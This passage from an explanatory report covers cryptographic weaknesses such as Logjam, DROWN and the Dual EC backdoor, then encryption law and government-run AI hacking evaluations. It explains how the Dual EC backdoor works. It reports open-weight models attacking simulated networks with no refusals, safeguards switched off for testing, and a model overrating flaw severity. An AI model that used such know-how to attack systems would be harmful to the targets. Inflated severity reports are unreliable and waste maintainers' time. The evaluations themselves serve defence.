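A second attack, Logjam, exploited the export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In Diffie-Hellman, both sides know a prime *p* and a number *g*. One side picks a secret *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*, the other picks a secret *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*, and both can then calculate their shared secret, *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*. An eavesdropper would have to work out *a* or *b* from the numbers sent, which is extremely slow if *p* is large enough, but export-grade primes had at most 512 bits.

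Most of the eavesdropper's work depends only on the prime, so one long calculation can be reused against every server that uses the same prime. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) spent a week on this calculation for each of the two most common export primes, used by 92% of the exposed popular sites. They could then break a connection in about 70 seconds. Logjam worked without a browser bug because the signature didn't cover which encryption option the server had chosen, so the attacker could pass off an export-grade prime as an ordinary one. Browser makers responded by refusing short primes.

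In March 2016 a third attack, DROWN, used export ciphers in a 1995 protocol to break modern connections to servers that used the same key for the old and new protocols.

| Attack | Popular HTTPS sites exposed | All HTTPS servers with trusted certificates exposed |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 9.6% | 36.7% |
| Logjam | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| DROWN | 25% | 22% |

Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the United States had lifted its export rules earlier. The rules do explain where the weak encryption options came from, but software makers and administrators then had fifteen years to remove them. The scans measure how many systems could be attacked, and nobody knows how often criminals or spies used these attacks.

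Adrian and colleagues found a related danger that the export rules didn't cause. They estimated that a state would have the resources for the long calculation needed to break a 1,024-bit prime, and that breaking the most common one would let the state read traffic to 18% of popular HTTPS sites. Leaked NSA documents about private networks are consistent with the agency having done this.

### Dual EC and Juniper's firewalls

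Dual EC was a random-number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) recounts that after Snowden's disclosures, many observers suspected the NSA had deliberately built a weakness into it.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. In each round it multiplies a secret number *s* by Q to produce its output, and multiplies *s* by P to produce the next secret. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. That person can multiply the output *s*Q by *d* to get *s*P, and so learn the next secret. They can then predict every later number the generator produces, including encryption keys. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but they only have to try about 65,000 possibilities to recover the missing bits. Anyone who doesn't know *d* faces a problem as hard as breaking an elliptic-curve key.

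Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008 with its own choice of Q. A second generator was supposed to scramble the output, but a programming error made the firewall skip this step. In 2012 intruders replaced Q in Juniper's code with their own value. Anyone who knew the matching *d* could then decrypt the private network connections that the firewalls protected. Juniper discovered the change only in December 2015. A team led by Stephen Checkoway reconstructed this history the following year by comparing successive versions of the firewall's software.

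The intruders needed to change very little, because the generator's design already allowed for a secret key. They could have attacked Juniper's customers in other ways, and they also planted a password that let them log in to the firewalls. But the change to Q was hard to spot, because it replaced one long random-looking number with another. If the NSA did design Dual EC so that only it could exploit the weakness, it failed to foresee that someone else could change the points.

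### Salt Typhoon and the telephone networks

A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap them. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several American telecommunications companies. By the end of the year officials had counted nine. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

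That December, officials urged Americans to use encrypted messaging where they could. In written guidance, CISA told people at high risk of attack, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encryption. The FBI had warned for the previous decade that this kind of encryption obstructed its work.

The public evidence on Salt Typhoon indicates that wiretap systems hold information foreign spies want, and that some of the country's largest companies failed to protect it. Critics of lawful access often cite the hack as proof that access built for the police will also let in spies, but the evidence does not establish this. Officials have not published a full account of how the hackers got in or moved around. A telephone company also has to keep call records for billing and can decrypt many of the calls it carries, so intruders could have stolen a good deal from a network with no wiretap system.

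### What the wiretap figures measure

The best regular statistics on how much encryption hinders investigators come from the American courts, which publish an annual count of wiretaps in criminal cases. The figures below combine state and federal cases and come from U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* and earlier editions, and from The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016).

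| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption encountered | Police could not decipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | at least 4 |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 425 |
| 2024 | about 2,300 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

The share of authorised wiretaps that encountered encryption rose from about 0.3% to 30% in the ten years to 2025, and police now seldom get past it. The true share for 2025 is probably higher, because the total includes 329 wiretaps for which the courts had no usable report from prosecutors. Encryption appeared in about 37% of the rest.

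These numbers don't measure how many investigations failed. A suspect may send some messages through an encrypted app and still make ordinary calls that the same wiretap records. Arrests from wiretaps rose by 3% in 2025 while the number of wiretaps fell by 24%, but cases differ so much in size that this is weak evidence either way.

The count may also leave out the most serious effect. Amy Hess, then a senior FBI official, argued in 2015 that agents don't bother to apply for a wiretap when they expect the suspect to use encryption. Wiretaps have fallen 58% since 2015, which is consistent with her argument, but part of the fall has other causes. The Drug Enforcement Administration reported 741 fewer wiretaps in 2025 than in 2024, after clearing a backlog of old cases, and the Department of Homeland Security attributed its own drop partly to government shutdowns and staff losses.

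Hess also admitted that the FBI had done a "really bad job" of collecting data on the problem, as The Intercept's *FBI keeps telling purely theoretical encryption horror stories* (2015) reports. Its data on locked phones was little better. For a time, officials said the bureau had about 7,500 devices it could not open, a figure the National Academies of Sciences repeated in a study of encryption policy. The FBI later cut its estimate to between one and two thousand.

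### Reports of child abuse

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but doesn't require them to look for it. Many look anyway, mainly by comparing users' images with a database of known abuse images, but they can't do this on their own servers if the messages are end-to-end encrypted. Reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024.

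Most of that fall occurred because the centre began letting companies combine related reports. The 2024 total was 29.2 million when counted as separate incidents. Facebook Messenger began switching to end-to-end encryption by default in December 2023, which may explain much of the remaining fall of about seven million.

That number is hard to translate into a number of children harmed. Facebook analysed two months of its reports in 2020 and found that copies of six videos made up more than half of the material. Losing a million reports of one old video might barely hinder the police, but losing a single report of new abuse could leave a child in danger. Services can still act when a recipient reports an encrypted message, but this is little help if the recipient is a frightened child or another abuser. Encryption has probably hidden some serious crimes from the police, but there are no public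 data on how many.

### Breaking into devices instead

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had one attacker's work iPhone and legal permission to search it, but the phone could erase its data after too many wrong passcodes. In February 2016 the government obtained a court order for Apple to write a version of its operating system without this feature and sign it so that the phone would accept it. The FBI could then try every possible passcode, which is quick if the code is only a few digits long.

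Apple refused. It argued that the All Writs Act, which the government relied on, did not give it this power, and that forcing Apple to write and sign code would violate the company's constitutional rights, including freedom of speech. The dispute ended without a ruling when the FBI paid an outside company to open the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that an FBI unit with contacts at such companies had begun asking them for help only days before the government went to court.

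Monteiro cites a study that found more than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had bought tools for breaking into phones, including the fifty largest local police forces and every state force. Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze and two colleagues argue that such lawful hacking is better than compulsory access, which would expose everyone by adding a deliberate weakness. Because software always contains flaws, they say, police should use existing ones under strict legal controls and generally report them to the manufacturer for repair.

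Police hacking also creates security risks. Thieves took 900 gigabytes of data from the phone-hacking company Cellebrite in 2017, and extortionists reportedly obtained source code from its competitor Grayshift. When police buy hacking tools, they reward companies for keeping flaws secret, which leaves the same phones open to criminals. If AI helps manufacturers find and repair flaws faster, police may have fewer left to use.

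Police had their largest known success against encrypted messaging by hacking a whole service. The service, EncroChat, sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, and many of its customers were criminals. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators used the company's server in France to install malware that copied messages from the phones. By June 2023, according to the EU police agency Europol, the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests and the seizure or freezing of almost €900 million. Defence lawyers in several countries challenged the evidence, partly because police had collected messages from tens of thousands of phones without first suspecting each user.

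EncroChat was an unusually good target because so many of its customers were criminals. The same operation against WhatsApp would have searched the phones of billions of innocent people. Lawful hacking therefore recovers some of what encryption hides, but it works best against particular suspects or specialised services. It can't replace the automatic searches for abuse images that companies used to run.

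### Can anyone build access safely?

Exceptional access means giving the state a guaranteed way to read encrypted data. *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by fifteen security researchers, several of whom had also worked on the 1997 report on key recovery, sets out the standard technical argument against it, with three main objections. First, apps such as Signal delete each key after use, but guaranteed access would require keeping some way to recover old messages. Second, adding access makes a system more complicated and therefore more prone to flaws. Third, the access keys would attract thieves, as Clipper's stored keys would have. The researchers also asked which governments would get access, since a company that gives the FBI access would face the same demand from China.

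Other researchers have tried to answer these objections with what Monteiro calls lawful-surveillance protocols, which use cryptography to limit what the police can do. In Stefan Savage's design, each phone stores its own unlocking key, so there is no central database to steal. Mass surveillance is impractical under this design because police must physically hold each phone for a set period before the mechanism works, they need the manufacturer's help, and the phone notifies its owner of the attempt afterwards.

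The manufacturer would still have to guard a valuable secret, which Savage compares to the keys manufacturers already use to sign software updates. The cryptographer Matthew Green replies that a company might sign an update once a month, whereas police requests would arrive all day and many more employees would need access. Mayank Varia suggests handling requests only as often as the company signs updates, which weakens Green's objection but would make the police wait.

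Giving police limited access is harder for messages in transit than for stored data, because police want to intercept messages remotely, so a design can't require them to have the phone. Charles Wright and Varia propose "crumple zones", which make each key just weak enough to break at great expense. Setting up would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and decrypting each message would then cost between a thousand and a million dollars. The expense is meant to limit surveillance, but a hostile state could pay it too, and the mathematics doesn't require a court order. Another design, ARLEAS, requires a judge's authorisation and a public record of each interception before anyone can decrypt, though a corrupt judge and a corrupt police force could still abuse it together.

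Researchers on both sides, including Savage, agree that no existing proposal is ready for billions of phones. That is a strong reason for legislators not to mandate one now. But as the computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum points out, nobody has proved that safe access is impossible.

Monteiro argues that opponents of government access to encrypted data have relied too heavily on security arguments. If someone found a way to provide access securely, these opponents would have few arguments left, and even an imperfect scheme might improve security overall if governments stopped buying hacking tools in exchange. Monteiro thinks privacy must include more than security, because every such scheme would build surveillance equipment into the devices of people who are not suspected of anything.

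### What the law allowed by late 2026

The United Kingdom has gone furthest among Western democracies in using existing law against a particular encrypted service. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government secretly order a company to change its services to assist investigations (Schneier, 2026, *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*). Apple withdrew encrypted backups from British users because of such an order, called a technical capability notice. American officials objected, and news outlets reported that Britain had agreed to drop the order, then that it had issued a second one covering only British users' data.

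On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court for national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would endanger national security. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes the government as saying the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep an ability it had used for years to help the police. In the government's view, Apple was removing an existing power to search. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice was lawful and plans to hear that question in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) notes that users outside Britain could still turn on the encryption protection.

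In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia could not require a messaging service to keep the ability to decrypt messages, because this would endanger every user. The judgment may help Apple's case, but its reasoning might not apply to a surveillance method that left other users safe. Progress on lawful-surveillance protocols could therefore change the legal position as well as the technical one.

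The European Union has moved in the opposite direction from Britain, at least for now. In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules against child sexual abuse that could have required services to scan encrypted messages. One way to do this is client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks images before the app encrypts them. Apple announced such a system for photographs in 2021 and later abandoned it. Client-side scanning leaves the encryption mathematically intact, but the user's device searches for whatever material the authorities list.

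By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from the permanent EU rules on scanning messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). A temporary regulation adopted in July, which lets companies voluntarily scan other messages until April 2028, also excludes them. The remaining dispute is over how much unencrypted material companies may scan. At least nine governments want to include new images and attempts to groom children, while the European Parliament insists on targeted searches approved by a judge, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). Patrick Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning. Negotiators were due to meet again on 8 December.

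Some countries' laws are less favourable to strong encryption. China requires internet companies to help the authorities with decryption. India requires large messaging services to identify who first sent a message when a court or authorised official orders it, though not to reveal what the message said.

A determined person can still download strong encryption in any of these countries, much as people did with PGP in the 1990s. Most people depend on whatever their phone maker or messaging service provides, and those companies obey governments that can fine them or shut them out of a market. Britain removed an encrypted backup service from the whole country with one secret notice to a single company. Encryption gave people protection that surveillance law had not, but its use by billions of people has lasted only where legislators and courts have allowed companies to offer it.

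## Tests of how long defenders have before AI capabilities spread

Browser makers and websites took about seven years to encrypt most web traffic, but organisations defending against AI-assisted hacking may have only months before an open-weight model matches today's best closed ones. (Developers of closed models keep the parameters private, so they can monitor users and cut them off.) Researchers can estimate the length of this adaptation buffer from training costs, using the formula given earlier, or directly, by giving open-weight and closed models the same hacking tests.

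### How far open-weight models trailed in mid-2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, and closed models have always scored highest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matches the best recent open-weight models with older closed models that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases.

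AISI's first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding vulnerabilities or analysing how a program works. It sorted them by the experience that a person would typically need:

| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
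| Expert | Over 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

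The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even when it was new.

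AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range describes the leading open-weight model, since V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated network. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and because a model that stalls might lack hacking skill or might be bad at following a long plan.

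The open-weight models were much cheaper. An attempt that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other companies, so real costs may differ. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt, but repeated attempts would help only with steps that the model sometimes completes.

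AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Small token budgets can also make a model look much less capable than it is. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus Research measured the task length, in hours of expert work, at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.3 Codex this was 3.1 hours, but it rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers repeated the failed tasks with 10 million tokens. They put Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 model 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. Since 2024 this task length had also doubled about every 5.7 months, so an open-weight model with that lag can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

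### Kimi K3 and the gap in writing exploits

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights soon afterwards. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together before the weights were published. Their report, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), includes results from ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and scores how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the target run any program.

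The table combines the joint report with additional figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 performed clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading closed models. But it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven of ten. An attacker who can make many attempts may care more about that one success than about the model's average performance.

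Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on, so for ordinary users the difference between Kimi K3 and the closed models was smaller than it appears from the scores. The results were also preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

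### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate skills. An attacker needs both, while a defender can often repair a flaw without ever writing an exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence on each skill for Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from general sale in April 2026. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

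There is good evidence of a leap in AI models' ability to write exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure this skill, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some early comparisons found the two models equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

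Mythos Preview's improvement at finding flaws is harder to measure, because the existing tests had become too easy. Epoch AI instead found that 21 large organisations' reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to the organisations in Project Glasswing, so they may have found more flaws because they searched harder. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

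Epoch AI concluded that earlier models could already find flaws very well. Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, both of which save people time.

This suggests that the buffer is different for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Defenders could already search their own code with cheap, widely available models, so they could start without access to Mythos Preview. The ability to turn a known flaw into an attack was still scarce. When it spreads, people who are slow to install patches will be most at risk, because attackers can learn of a flaw from the announcement of its patch.

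### An open-weight model catches up

In July, AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. Kimi K3 did not match them. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once.

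Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October and published its weights on 4 November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that it was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The institute compared the two models on three harder simulated networks, which it had built since April. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives AISI's results for each:

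- The first network followed basic security guidance and had antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two.
- In the second, the model started outside the network, most machines had current repairs, and user accounts had fewer privileges. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never did, but its average performance was similar.
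- The third, called Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Both models failed in all twelve attempts.

Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successes cost about $42. It refused none of the tasks, even though AISI used the model as Moonshot offered it.

Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI. An open-weight model has therefore very probably matched Mythos Preview at attacking simulated networks, almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. We don't know whether the same is true of writing exploits, which AISI did not test this time. Barry used Epoch AI's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model.

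Open-weight models generally lag less in overall ability than in hacking. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different general index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released, compared with 71 to 175 days for other prominent open-weight models.

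| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking tasks (*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*) | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| 32-step network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Index of security tests (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Newer simulated networks (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
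| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months |

These lags start at a closed model's public release, so they exclude any time its developer had the model before then. That time helps defenders only if the developer shares the model with them, as Anthropic did through Glasswing.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also arrived sooner than the earlier trends implied. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of schedule and open-weight models ran four to seven months behind the frontier, those models should have taken 11 to 14 months to match it, but on simulated networks they took about seven. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's estimate has a wide margin of error and mostly concerns exploits. Still, it is some evidence that a bigger leap at the frontier doesn't give defenders proportionately more time. After seven months, the slow defenders in the earlier example, who halve their exposure every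 year, would still have about two thirds of their systems exposed.

Closed frontier models have also become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into the hardest network in every completed attempt. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to reach today's frontier abilities during 2027.

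### Why capabilities spread within months

Developers can make an existing model much more capable. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Moonshot went from one successful network attack in ten to the level of Mythos 5 without having to train a new model from scratch.

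Hacking skill also tends to come with general programming skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as post-training increased. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the varied mix used to train the model. It removed both before the open-weight release. On Moonshot's own test of exploit writing, the released version still solved 81.0% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal, so the removal doubled the failure rate.

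Such a model becomes widely available only if somebody decides to publish it. Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as those checking old code that rarely gets a security review. It says it doesn't want open-weight models to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro is less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. A developer that published only models meeting that condition would guarantee defenders a buffer of at least three months. But Maier points out that outsiders can't check Moonshot's comparison, because the company used an internal test.

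Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a company copying its models' answers would collect few examples of such help.

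If The Decoder's hypothesis is right, safeguards on a closed model can give defenders more time by denying examples to imitators as well as to criminals. The two institutes did not test this hypothesis. Moonshot's account of Kimi K3.1 Pro also suggests that a developer can close much of the gap through its own training, so blocking distillation might only delay the spread of hacking skill.

Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than a laptop has. But its licence lets organisations run and modify it on their own equipment, and smaller models keep improving. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for one fairly modest score on general tests had fallen about tenfold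 in a year. At that rate, in two years a model would need only about 28 billion parameters to match Kimi K3, small enough for a powerful home computer. This estimate is rough because nobody has shown that the size needed for advanced hacking is falling as fast, and Puri warns that some developers may have tuned their models to do well on the tests.

### What a simulated network leaves out

None of AISI's simulated networks contains an active defender. A real security team might notice an intruder, disconnect the affected machines and change the passwords, but in the tests setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model. The 32-step network also has a route to the end that was built in deliberately, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The newer networks fix some of these faults by adding antivirus software and, in one case, starting the model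 outside the network, but they still have no cloud services, which many companies depend on.

The number of attempts is also small. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the tests can't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is slightly better or worse than Mythos 5. The estimated lags are more reliable than this small sample might suggest, because several groups using quite different tests have found open-weight models four to seven months behind.

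Other omissions make the test results too reassuring. The models worked alone, but a skilled criminal could step in when one got stuck. An attacker can also try thousands of organisations and needs only a few to be careless.

The simulated networks have no defenders, so they differ most from those of large companies, which monitor their networks day and night. They more closely resemble the networks of many small firms and local utilities, which nobody monitors.

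## What AI-assisted cyber defence has fixed so far

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders almost seven months with Mythos Preview before an open-weight model matched it at attacking simulated networks. In that time, finding flaws became much easier than repairing them. Companies fixed record numbers of flaws in their own software, but open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

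### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic chose partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft because one repair to their software protects everyone who uses it. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the programme began to expand in June. In October Anthropic merged it with a scheme for vetted security professionals, creating three tiers of access, according to Todd (2026) in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

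By Anthropic's count, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own code by 22 May. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. There is no public total of how many the partners have fixed.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that this is the only part of the programme outsiders can measure, because Anthropic publishes figures for it.

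### From a suspected flaw to a repaired device

One of Mythos Preview's discoveries was in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The model wrote an exploit that could forge certificates, so a criminal's copy of a bank's website would have looked genuine. A flaw like this normally goes through five steps:

1. The model flags a candidate, which is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet.
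2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
3. Anthropic or the firm checks that no fix exists and sends a private report to the project's maintainers.
4. The maintainers write, test and release a patch. For serious flaws this took two weeks on average.
5. Everyone who uses the software installs the new version. A company that built wolfSSL into a router, for example, has to update the router's own software and get it to customers.

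wolfSSL's maintainers have released their patch. Anthropic's figures stop at that step, so they don't show how many devices have installed it.

Anthropic generally publishes details of a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch. By 22 May, its models had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source code. The table shows what happened to those rated high or critical in severity.

| Stage | Serious flaws by 22 May 2026 |
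|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include 175 that Anthropic sent without human assessment, because some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports.)

Nine in ten of the assessed candidates were real, so false alarms explain little of the drop from 6,202 to 75. Most candidates had not yet been assessed, and 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

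Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. On patching, Anthropic's May update had already said that most reports were still within their 90-day window and that many more patches would follow.

More patches followed, but slowly. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities, and maintainers had patched 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, the models added about 91 candidate flaws a day, Anthropic reported about 21, and maintainers patched about three.

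The 90-day window no longer explains the delay. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. At that rate, the unpatched share would halve about every seven and a half months, slightly longer than open-weight models took to catch up with Mythos Preview. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true number of fixes may be higher. But crediting every patch to the oldest reports pushes the estimate up, and the estimate excludes the time people take to install patches.

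### The dispute over Anthropic's figures

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is the programme's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at 217, about a third of Anthropic's figure.

Both numbers come from Anthropic. Its dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Its ledger lists individual findings, at first only as hashes, which commit Anthropic to the details without revealing them. Anthropic adds the details when a finding's disclosure window closes. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity compared the two in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the gap between them has grown since.

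| Date in 2026 | Patched, according to the dashboard | Fixed, according to the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | 97 | 27 |
| Early September | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 629 | 217 |

The dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September, but eight weeks later, at the November update, the ledger showed only 217. Some lag is natural because Anthropic usually waits 45 days after a patch before publishing technical details, but that wait is too short to explain the gap.

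VulnCheck's own research suggests that the ledger's count is too low. The company has traced 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, and maintainers commonly publish an entry when they release a fix. The dashboard's total is therefore probably more accurate, although outsiders can't check each flaw it counts.

The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as bugs that match other Anthropic findings. VulnCheck also misread these as a sign that other researchers had found the same flaws while Anthropic delayed. Garrity's September review is better evidence for VulnCheck's concern about delay, because it identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

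VulnCheck's doubts about severity are stronger. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's own reviewers found something similar in May, when they confirmed 62% of the assessed flaws as serious. Inflated ratings waste time because maintainers have to treat ordinary bugs as emergencies until they have checked them.

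Anthropic also reports on its dashboard that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. That figure covers only the 17% of candidates the outside firms had reviewed, and it includes flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most serious, so the rest may well be of lower quality.

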